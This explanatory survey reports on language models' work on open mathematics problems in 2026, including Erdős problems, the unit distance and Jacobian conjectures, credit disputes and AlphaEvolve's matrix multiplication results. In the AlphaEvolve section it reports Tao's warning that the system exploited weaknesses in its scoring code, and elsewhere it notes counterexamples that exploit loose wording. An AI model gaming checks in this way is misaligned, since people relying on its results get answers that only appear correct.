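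The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and the number of conjectures resolved rose to five. The total cost was more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark itself.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
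| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures, two to five per conjecture, and none succeeded. Some of these failures may be due to the Lean requirement, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalise it within the budget.

Problem 74 is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Two colours are enough if the graph has no odd cycles, which are closed loops with an odd number of lines. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi considered infinite graphs that are close to having no odd cycles. Any part of such a graph with n points can be made free of them by deleting at most f(n) lines, where f(n) grows without limit but very slowly. They suspected that such a graph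 could need infinitely many colours, however slowly f(n) grew.

GPT-6 Astra proved that if f(n) grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. Adamczewski and Bloom outline the proof:

1. A standard argument reduces the problem to finite graphs.
2. Delete a few lines so that no short odd cycles remain. Delete a few more to remove slightly longer ones, and continue until there are no odd cycles left. Two colours are now enough.
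3. Put the deleted lines back, one stage at a time. Each stage restores only a few lines, so a third colour can fix any clashes, as long as the proof keeps careful control of where that colour appears.

They describe this argument as elementary. On a first look, they think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments. The four proofs of problem 126 also contain three, while the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same. Problem 126 concerns how few primes can divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n, and GPT-6 Astra's best proof raised this bound to a constant times √n. Its other arguments gave bounds with smaller powers of n.

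This variety is evidence that GPT-6 Astra was not reciting a proof the researchers had overlooked. A model that had memorised one proof would probably give the same argument each time, and three different arguments would require three overlooked sources. Problem 1 may have only one natural solution, so the repeated disproof is not evidence of recitation.

### Randomly drawn conjectures

Bloom chose unusually interesting problems, whereas Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) sampled problems at random for *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from mathematics preprints posted since February 2026. They took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen preprints and gave each one to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model did not resolve a conjecture, they tried GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then GPT-6 Astra Pro, giving each the earlier attempts as well.

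The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed 82 of these answers, at a median cost of about a dollar per conjecture, although it had resolved nothing in FrontierMath Erdős with $300 per problem. The two results are not directly comparable, since no computer or expert checked the OpenConjecture answers. A new session of the model that wrote each answer reviewed it, and 84% passed. Even so, a difference this large suggests that a model's apparent success on open problems depends heavily on which problems are chosen.

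Many of the counterexamples were unremarkable. Of those from the first two rounds that passed review, the models rated about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would routinely try them, and the rest as standard constructions. In the third round, they rated five of the six as nontrivial modifications of known examples. These ratings are a rough guide at best, because models rather than mathematicians made them.

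Other counterexamples exploited loose wording. One was a graph with a single point, which the model's output labeled a "literal counterexample". Another used the trivial group, an algebraic object with only one element. Conjectures often omit conditions that specialists would take for granted, so a model can refute the statement as written without refuting the intended claim. The reviewing models classified a significant share of the first two rounds' counterexamples as probably of this kind.

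Some of the proofs followed almost immediately from known results. Nine concerned conjectures that a revised or later preprint had already settled, and GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web. For three of the nine, the model still gave an independent argument. Jenne and colleagues warn that their figures are not rates of newly solved problems.

OpenAI has attempted far more problems, about 4,000, from which it released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, or roughly 18 for every 100 problems. The number of attempts is useful because companies usually announce only their successes. But as the Aletheia and OpenConjecture results show, readers can conclude little from such a ratio without knowing how the problems were chosen, how many solutions were already in the literature, and how many answered the intended question.

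### How much "unsolved" guarantees

If a problem is truly unsolved, no model can have memorised its solution. But it is hard to know that a problem is unsolved, even for people who specialise in collecting such problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection of open research problems, dropped a problem that came from a well-known list in group theory after a second review found the answer in the literature.

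A problem can also be unsolved because hardly anyone has tried it. Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on the 492 conjectures about number sequences that Tsoukalas and colleagues had used. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the sequence's entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives no links or references. *OEIS Open* concludes that most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. If a model proves one of these, the proof is new, but a competent mathematician might have been able to find one in an afternoon.

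Years of failed attempts are evidence that a problem is difficult, but they don't show that its solution needs an unfamiliar technique. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962, and mathematicians had proved many special cases. The conjecture is that every graph with n ≥ k points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected graph without cycles.

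GPT-6 Astra's proof takes every ordering of the graph's n points and counts the points joined to the first one. If the graph has m lines, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!. The proof then shows by induction that if some tree with k points is missing from the graph, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. It follows that m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more lines than that must contain the tree.

Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the most common techniques in this part of mathematics, but specialists who knew the technique had worked on the conjecture for decades without finding this use of it. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

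The originality of the solution to problem 571 is harder to judge. The problem concerns how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given smaller graph, and earlier researchers had settled many special cases. Bloom considers GPT-6 Astra's proof the most difficult of the five and expects it will take some time to understand how the proof relates to that earlier work.

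## Famous conjectures settled in 2026 and the origin of the ideas

In 2026, language models helped settle several famous problems that many specialists had failed to solve. These problems had no published solutions to copy, so the disputes are mostly about where the ideas came from.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

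Erdős did better by picking a longer distance that occurs often in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance is 1. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point can have eight others at distance √5, because a step of 1 in one direction and 2 in the other has that length. It can have 16 at distance √65 (65 = 5 × 13) and 32 at distance √1105 (1105 = 5 × 13 × 17). Each new prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the count.

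But the primes get larger, so each doubling needs a much bigger grid. The total is about n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, and the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 for every arrangement. The best proven upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model's proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, but it does not give a value for δ. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and their version gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of them, Will Sawin, raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

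The construction starts by treating the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Adding a number of length 1 to a point moves it by one unit, so a set has many unit distances if many length-1 numbers connect its points. Such numbers come from factoring primes. For example, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5².

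Erdős's grid uses this one number system and more and more primes. The model did the reverse, keeping the primes fixed and changing the number system. It used number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with roots of polynomial equations, just as this system adds i. The mathematicians' simplified version goes as follows:

1. Take larger and larger number fields in which a single prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors, with f growing without limit. Choosing factors from each pair gives a supply of length-1 numbers that can grow exponentially with f.
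2. Two things could cancel this gain. Some choices do not correspond to an actual number in the field, and the numbers in larger fields may be spread more thinly.
3. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 guarantees an endless tower of fields in which both losses grow at a limited exponential rate. Using 101 enough times over makes the gain grow faster.
4. The field's numbers form a lattice in a space with f complex coordinates. Take the ones inside a suitable box and keep one coordinate of each, which is a point in the plane. In fields of this type, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so the unit distances survive.

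The exponent does not fall to 1 because the number of points also grows exponentially with f. In an invented example, if a set has 1000^f points and each is one unit from 2^f others, the exponent settles at about 1.1 as f grows.

### Known ingredients and a new combination

Most of the proof's ingredients had already been published. Mathematicians had used infinite towers of number fields to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. The method of producing length-1 numbers resembles an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. The new step was to let the size of the field grow without limit in a problem about the plane. High-dimensional lattices are a less obvious thing to try in the plane than in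 codes and sphere packings, which already involve many dimensions.

Sawin explains why a specialist could have dismissed the idea. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one other number field and take more and more of its points. Every field gives the same bound as the grid, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that July, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size, without success. He had thought of letting the size grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Most people who worked on the problem had probably tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it.

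The objection that the technique was familiar is therefore weak, because although the parts were known, their combination was new, in the terms of the roses example. The connection was hard enough that a leading number theorist who was looking for a counterexample did not make it.

The mathematicians who checked the proof disagreed about how original it was. Arul Shankar thought it showed models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. But he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because proving the conjecture true seemed to require a major new idea.

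Gowers measured a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which experts could rebuild it. He guessed that the list for this proof would be fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalise the grid, and try ever larger fields while keeping the primes small. He suspected that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of Erdős's related conjecture on distinct distances would need a much longer list, though he called this wild speculation.

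Melanie Matchett Wood believed the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But without that proof, they would have had no particular reason to look. The experts made all these judgements after reading the solution, and Tsimerman warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

The model's written reasoning, which OpenAI released in abridged form, looks more like discovery than recall. Shankar noted that most of it is attempts at a counterexample, and that the model tried ideas from many areas before it reached the crucial one. OpenAI also says that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or put it in a harness that searches through proof strategies. According to the companion paper, the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved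 the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Only OpenAI can confirm how the run went, but on this account a harness contributed little to the result.

Within days, Anthropic employees reported that Claude Mythos could disprove the conjecture too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, isolated copies of the model worked on the problem, one copy summarised their approaches, and further copies continued from the summary. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model. The mathematician Daniel Litt called its result "a bit worse".

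A one-page disproof by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, is probably a version of this result. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, which documents a Lean version, explains that its construction gives more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances for every constant C but does not reach n^(1+δ). It therefore refutes the exact formula Erdős proposed in 1946 but leaves open whether the exponent tends to 1. This weaker bound can be proved with simpler fields, made by adding i and the square roots of primes such as 3, 7 and 11.

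Mythos took a different route, which is good evidence that it did not copy OpenAI's proof. But Anthropic's staff already knew the conjecture was false when they ran the test, and Gowers had put that fact first on his list of hints.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, the map then also sends distant points to different places, and another polynomial map can undo it.

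On 19 July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. With u standing for 1 + xy, it turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it within a day in the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

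Terence Tao discussed how anyone could have found the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. A brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. For three polynomials of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant one, and all of them must cancel, but each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

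Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three different pairs give the same cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of its three factors can be the linear one. But a small change to a pair moves its roots only slightly, so someone who knows roughly where the linear factor's root was can recover the new pair from the new cubic. This works as long as the two polynomials share no root and a rule fixes their scaling.

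The map therefore has both required properties, but its inputs are pairs of polynomials. Tao restricts the cubics to a well-chosen three-dimensional family and shows that three freely chosen numbers can describe the pairs. Writing the multiplication in terms of those numbers gives essentially the map that Alpöge announced. Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why this last step works.

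This reconstruction is not a record of how Alpöge and Claude found the map. Others soon found different explanations. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) credits David Speyer with one that uses the tangent lines of a plane curve, and *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gave another in September. Because several routes lead to the same formula, one cannot tell from the formula which route Alpöge and Claude took. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map, but this doesn't establish who contributed which idea.

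The counterexample is very unlikely to have been in the training data. It takes minutes to check, so a mathematician who had come across it would have had a disproof of a famous conjecture. Weinreich (2026), however, objects in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that the counterexample is easy to verify but its origin is much harder to see.

### The dispute over the "Ten advances"

On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions to, or major progress on, ten open problems, all from an internal version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote each proof in Lean. Specialists soon recognised some of the ideas.

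One OpenAI result improves the limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. Miller accused the company of research misconduct.

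Another result is a proof that non-sofic groups exist. A group, which is a type of algebraic structure, is sofic if rearrangements of finite lists can approximate every finite part of it. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, an author of the 2019 paper, still called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper, but he criticized the company for ignoring recent work in its publicity.

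OpenAI first said that there had been no progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade, but later corrected this. It told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

Those complaints concern published work, but in September Thom raised the possibility that unpublished ideas had reached the model through his own use of ChatGPT. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes the emails he made public. For months, Thom and a colleague had discussed with ChatGPT how to extend the 2019 work. He asked OpenAI whether those conversations were in the training data or were available to the model while it reasoned. Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

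Thom later called this answer dishonest because he thought it could cover only direct access, not training. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts. On 29 June he had turned off training on his conversations, but the setting does not show what OpenAI had done with earlier ones.

Thom's suspicion rests partly on the model's choice of method. He says that his approach was not the main one to the problem, and that OpenAI's detailed knowledge of it made him wonder how the model had found it. However, the approach was in print, and a model trained on the 2019 paper could have learned it there. The evidence would be much stronger if the proof contained a step that appeared in the conversations but nowhere in the literature. The CyberSec Guru's account does not identify such a step.

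### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous problem, with a million-dollar prize, is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes this version as much easier than the one without a force.

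Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the same problem with language models, including Codex. In an account that Smithsonian Magazine quotes, Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI employees whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. They told him it did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer. "I do not know whether our data was used," he writes, adding that he is not accusing anyone.

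Buckmaster also says news of the pair's result had reached OpenAI before the company found its proof. According to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the company's proof came together over the weekend before the announcement, which was after Buckmaster says the news arrived. Bubeck acknowledged that the proof's method was similar to the pair's. But he said OpenAI's model had solved the related Euler problem, about fluids without friction, in a totally different way, and he denied that the pair's prompts or proofs had gone into OpenAI's prompts.

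According to The CyberSec Guru, OpenAI said that it had accessed no specific user data, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data derived from the pair's usage had helped to improve its models. The pair had used OpenAI's models for most of a year, according to Willison, so such data could have covered much of their project.

### Evidence about the source of an idea

An idea from someone else's work could have reached a model through training text, users' prompts or people at the company that developed it. The company might have trained the model on those prompts or let it look them up during a run.

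| Route | What would happen | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer trains the model on a paper that contains the idea | The paper's date, the training cutoff and a search of the training data |
| Prompts used in training | The developer trains the model on conversations, or on data derived from them | Records of the data behind each version, and a rerun with a version trained without the conversations |
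| Prompts looked up during the run | The model opens stored conversations or drafts | Logs of everything the model opened |
| Word of mouth | Staff hear of a result, then choose the problem or hint at the method | Dated messages between staff, and the complete prompts |

OpenAI holds most of this evidence. The blog post *A Modest Proposal* urges mathematicians to demand that the company document which agents and training data it used for the Navier–Stokes proof, what prompts it gave, and when. Prompts and logs could largely settle whether the model looked up the drafts or received a hint, but not what it learned in training. If a version of the model whose training ended before the project began could find the same proof, that would be good evidence that the model did not need the drafts.

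Outsiders can compare the two proofs, but a similar method is weak evidence of copying, because two capable solvers may find the same natural approach. In an experiment that Weinreich describes, Ronnie Cheng finished a paper on matroids, a kind of combinatorial structure, and gave the problem to a harness called Danus before releasing the paper. Danus had no access to the paper and produced an equivalent proof. Shared accidents, such as an odd choice of labels or the same mistake, would be stronger evidence of copying. A different solution to the Euler problem is some evidence that the model had not absorbed the pair's whole project.

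The dates are compatible with OpenAI having heard of the pair's work by word of mouth. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement. Even a rumour with no mathematical detail can help, because people learn from it which problem is within reach and perhaps which answer to expect. Willison suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists might lead people to spend millions of dollars on models to get there first. If OpenAI had heard such a rumour, the model would still have had to find the proof, but the decision to try it on this problem would not have been independent of the pair's work.

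### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, also made with heavy use of AI, that a fluid can blow up without outside force. The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

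*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, instead of a conventional paper.

Little is public about Alpöge's contribution. Alpöge is a mathematician, so "working with Claude" could mean anything from posing the question to supplying the main idea. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had already made a major improvement on decades-old work on the hypothesis. This makes it plausible that Claude contributed a lot to the final proof, but it doesn't show how the two divided the work.

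Lean guarantees that the proof is correct, and since no earlier proof was known, neither Claude nor Alpöge could have copied one. But Lean does not record who thought of each step, and 17 million lines are far too many for a person to search for the main idea. Dated conversations between Alpöge and Claude would be more useful for tracing the ideas. Until they are public, the proof is much stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model can do alone.

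### Credit and novelty

The unit distance disproof is a good example of a model finding something that was not in its training data, but a single success cannot show how often the model would succeed. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Wood points out that the result leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Similarly, OpenAI's estimate that its ten August results cost about $2,000 in tokens covers only the problems the company selected.

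Mathematicians assign credit by different rules from those used to judge whether an idea was new to the model. The model Aletheia lost priority on Erdős problem 935 to an online comment that it could not have seen. By contrast, the limit in the August sphere-packing result was new, but the proof did not acknowledge its debt to Miller.

Missing citations are also harder to interpret when a model wrote the proof. Wood notes that when a person fails to cite closely related work, mathematicians assume the person did not know of it. They cannot assume this of a model that may have trained on the work. A citation gives much less credit than shared authorship. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, opposes listing mathematicians as authors because their work is in the training data, even if that were possible.

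It is unclear whether the model found its Navier–Stokes proof independently. If OpenAI's staff only heard that a solution existed, the model could still have found the proof itself, though Buckmaster and Alpöge would deserve credit for showing that the problem was within reach. If their drafts helped to train the model, the proof would no longer be good evidence that the model found the method independently.

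## Algorithms discovered with language models

A new algorithm is often easier to judge than a new proof because a computer can run it, check its output and count its steps. If it beats every published algorithm, the model cannot have copied it from the literature. Google DeepMind has built several systems that search for such algorithms. AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023) learned by trial and error in a game-like setting and were not language models. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the code.

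### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) presented FunSearch. FunSearch's best-known result concerns points with eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of these points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

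Taking every point made up only of 0s and 1s gives a cap set of 256 points. No coordinate can then show three different values, so three points on a line would have to be identical. Mathematicians had found a cap set of 496 points, and FunSearch found one of 512. It works like this:

1. A person writes a program skeleton. The skeleton sorts all 6,561 points by priority, then goes down the list and keeps each point that forms no line with two points it has already kept.
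2. The person also writes a scoring function, which in this case counts the points that the skeleton kept.
3. The language model writes the missing piece, a function that gives each point its priority.
4. The harness runs the program, discards versions that crash, and stores the others with their scores.
5. The harness puts some of the best versions into the next prompt and asks the model for a better one.

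A harness that generates candidates, scores them and feeds them back in this way is called a search loop. The skeleton guarantees that the result is a cap set, however bad the priority function is, so the model can only affect its size. The model also doesn't have to list 512 points, because a short rule can describe a large set if the set is symmetric enough.

Nobody had published a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions before FunSearch found one, so its model could not have recalled it. It is less clear how much insight the model contributed. FunSearch drew millions of samples from the model, and with that many attempts, a variation on earlier code can succeed by luck.

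### What AlphaEvolve changed

Google DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. The table draws on the comparison by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model rewrites | One function of up to 20 lines | A whole file, with changes to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
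| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small ones, with no benefit from larger ones | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, with better results from stronger models |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, their scores, instructions and sometimes literature |

A person still supplies the scoring function and a working program to start from. On many mathematical problems, the model in AlphaEvolve writes a search program instead of constructing the answer directly. The program has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. AlphaEvolve often replaces programs that make large gains early on with others that are better at small refinements.

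Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, starting each time from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The matches are weaker evidence of novelty, because those constructions may have been in the model's training data. The improvements could not have come from the literature, but some were tiny. AlphaEvolve lowered a bound in an Erdős problem about overlapping sets from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In eleven dimensions, it fitted 593 balls around a central ball of the same size, all touching it, which is one more than the previous record.

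### From 49 products to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying them directly from the definition takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 numbers in the answer is a sum of four products.

In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven products instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so multiplying two of them with Strassen's method takes seven block products of seven products each, or 49 in total. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48.

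Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied to larger matrices by treating blocks as if they were numbers. A 16×16 matrix is a 4×4 grid of 4×4 blocks, so the new method uses 48 × 48 = 2,304 multiplications where Strassen's uses 2,401. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, the totals are about 255 million and 282 million, a saving of almost 10%, compared with 2% for 4×4 matrices.

If n = 4ᵏ, the new method needs 48ᵏ products, which equals n raised to the power log 48 / log 4. This exponent is about 2.792, compared with about 2.807 for Strassen's method. Additions don't affect the exponent, because adding two blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them.

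The language models in AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that searched for the 48-product method, but did not write the method itself. The method computes 48 products, each multiplying a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, then combines the products into the answer using further weights. It has 2,304 weights in total. A numerical optimiser can search for them by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimiser of this kind as a starting point.

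Novikov and colleagues print the changes, which took 15 rounds. The models added random noise to help the search explore, and penalties for large weights and for weights not close to whole or half numbers. They also made the optimiser replace some weights at random and changed the range of settings it tried. The improved optimiser then found the weights. The scoring program rounded them to whole or half numbers and checked that the method was exact.

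Most of these changes are common in machine learning, so critics are right that the models used familiar techniques. One change was partly the researchers' idea, because their prompt had asked for weights close to whole numbers. The critics' point does not apply to the 48-product method itself, as the next objections show.

### Was 48 already known?

In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd had published a technique that multiplies 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 products. It uses the identity

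a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

Each of the 16 numbers in the answer needs two products of the form (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁), or 32 altogether. The products a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ each involve only one of the matrices, so the method can compute them once and reuse them. These add eight products for each matrix, bringing the total to 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

Both methods need entries that commute, meaning that xy = yx. For example, expanding the bracketed product above gives b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂. The two are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices, so neither method works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. They therefore can't be applied recursively to multiply larger matrices, and the 48-product method is interesting because it can.

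Novikov and colleagues mention in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but can't be applied recursively. Their abstract is easier to misread because it calls the result the first improvement on Strassen "in this setting" after 56 years, without explaining the restriction. AlphaTensor had also found a recursive method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

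Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first recursive method for multiplying 4×4 matrices over the complex numbers with 48 products, and lists 47 products as an open problem. Earlier methods used 48 and 46 products, but they do not work on blocks of a larger matrix, which recursion requires. The claim that AlphaEvolve was first therefore holds only for recursive methods.

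Another objection was that AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real ones. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised it in June 2025 in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so he calculated that the method could need from 50 to 144 real multiplications. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon used a symmetry of the problem to turn the method into one with only rational coefficients. Davis's objection was correct for the original method, but it no longer applies to the figure of 48 multiplications.

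The practical value is still doubtful. The new method uses fewer multiplications but more additions, and the additions matter for matrices of ordinary size. For enormous matrices, mathematicians already had methods in which the number of operations grows as roughly the 2.37th power of the matrix's width, although these are too unwieldy to use.

### Davis's wider criticisms

Davis was impressed by the range of problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded and by the drop from millions of samples to thousands. He was less sure that the results mattered. In eleven dimensions, for example, the best proven upper limit on the number of touching balls is 868, so raising the record from 592 to 593 closes very little of the gap. The earlier arrangement of 592 balls came from a general study of symmetry. Davis, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, found that approach more interesting than a search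 for one record.

He also wanted to know about the problems on which AlphaEvolve had failed to improve the record, since DeepMind had published only the 13 on which it succeeded. DeepMind had not reported how much human time and computing the work took or how many settings the researchers tried. AlphaEvolve has many adjustable settings, so outsiders could not tell how well it would work without expert tuning.

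Davis also objected to the publicity. AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a program can score the answers, but the paper's title refers to "scientific" discovery, and a Nature headline called the system a general-purpose science AI.

The later paper *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) answers some of these complaints. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported negative results as well as positive ones. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. It sometimes also generalized solutions for particular sizes into a formula that covered every size.

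Tao warned that AlphaEvolve was good at exploiting weaknesses in the scoring code. For example, if the code tolerated small errors when it checked the distances between points, the system might earn a high score by putting many points in almost the same place. The 48-product method does not have this problem, because anyone can verify it with exact algebra.

### A small gain in the exponent

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows with n. It is the smallest exponent that algorithms can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It cannot be less than 2, because the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Strassen's method shows that it is at most 2.807. Researchers had lowered this upper bound to 2.376 by 1990, but François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains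 since 1987 had been "small and … extremely difficult to obtain".

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the upper bound on ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn any solution of a certain optimisation problem into a bound on ω. Dupont and colleagues rewrote the problem so that a computer could adjust nearly 7 million numbers instead of about 25,000, and designed a new optimiser for it. These changes produced about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then modified the optimiser, and its modifications produced the rest.

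Better code may not account for all of AlphaEvolve's 40% gain. Each new version of the optimiser started from the best solution the previous version had found, so some of the gain could reflect a longer search. The researchers wrote that a much larger improvement would probably need new mathematical ideas.

### The proof that the exponent is 9/4

In late September, OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics included a proof that ω is below 2.258 for complex matrices, a gain about 700 times as large as the one in August. On 2 October, OpenAI lowered the upper bound to 9/4, or 2.25 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

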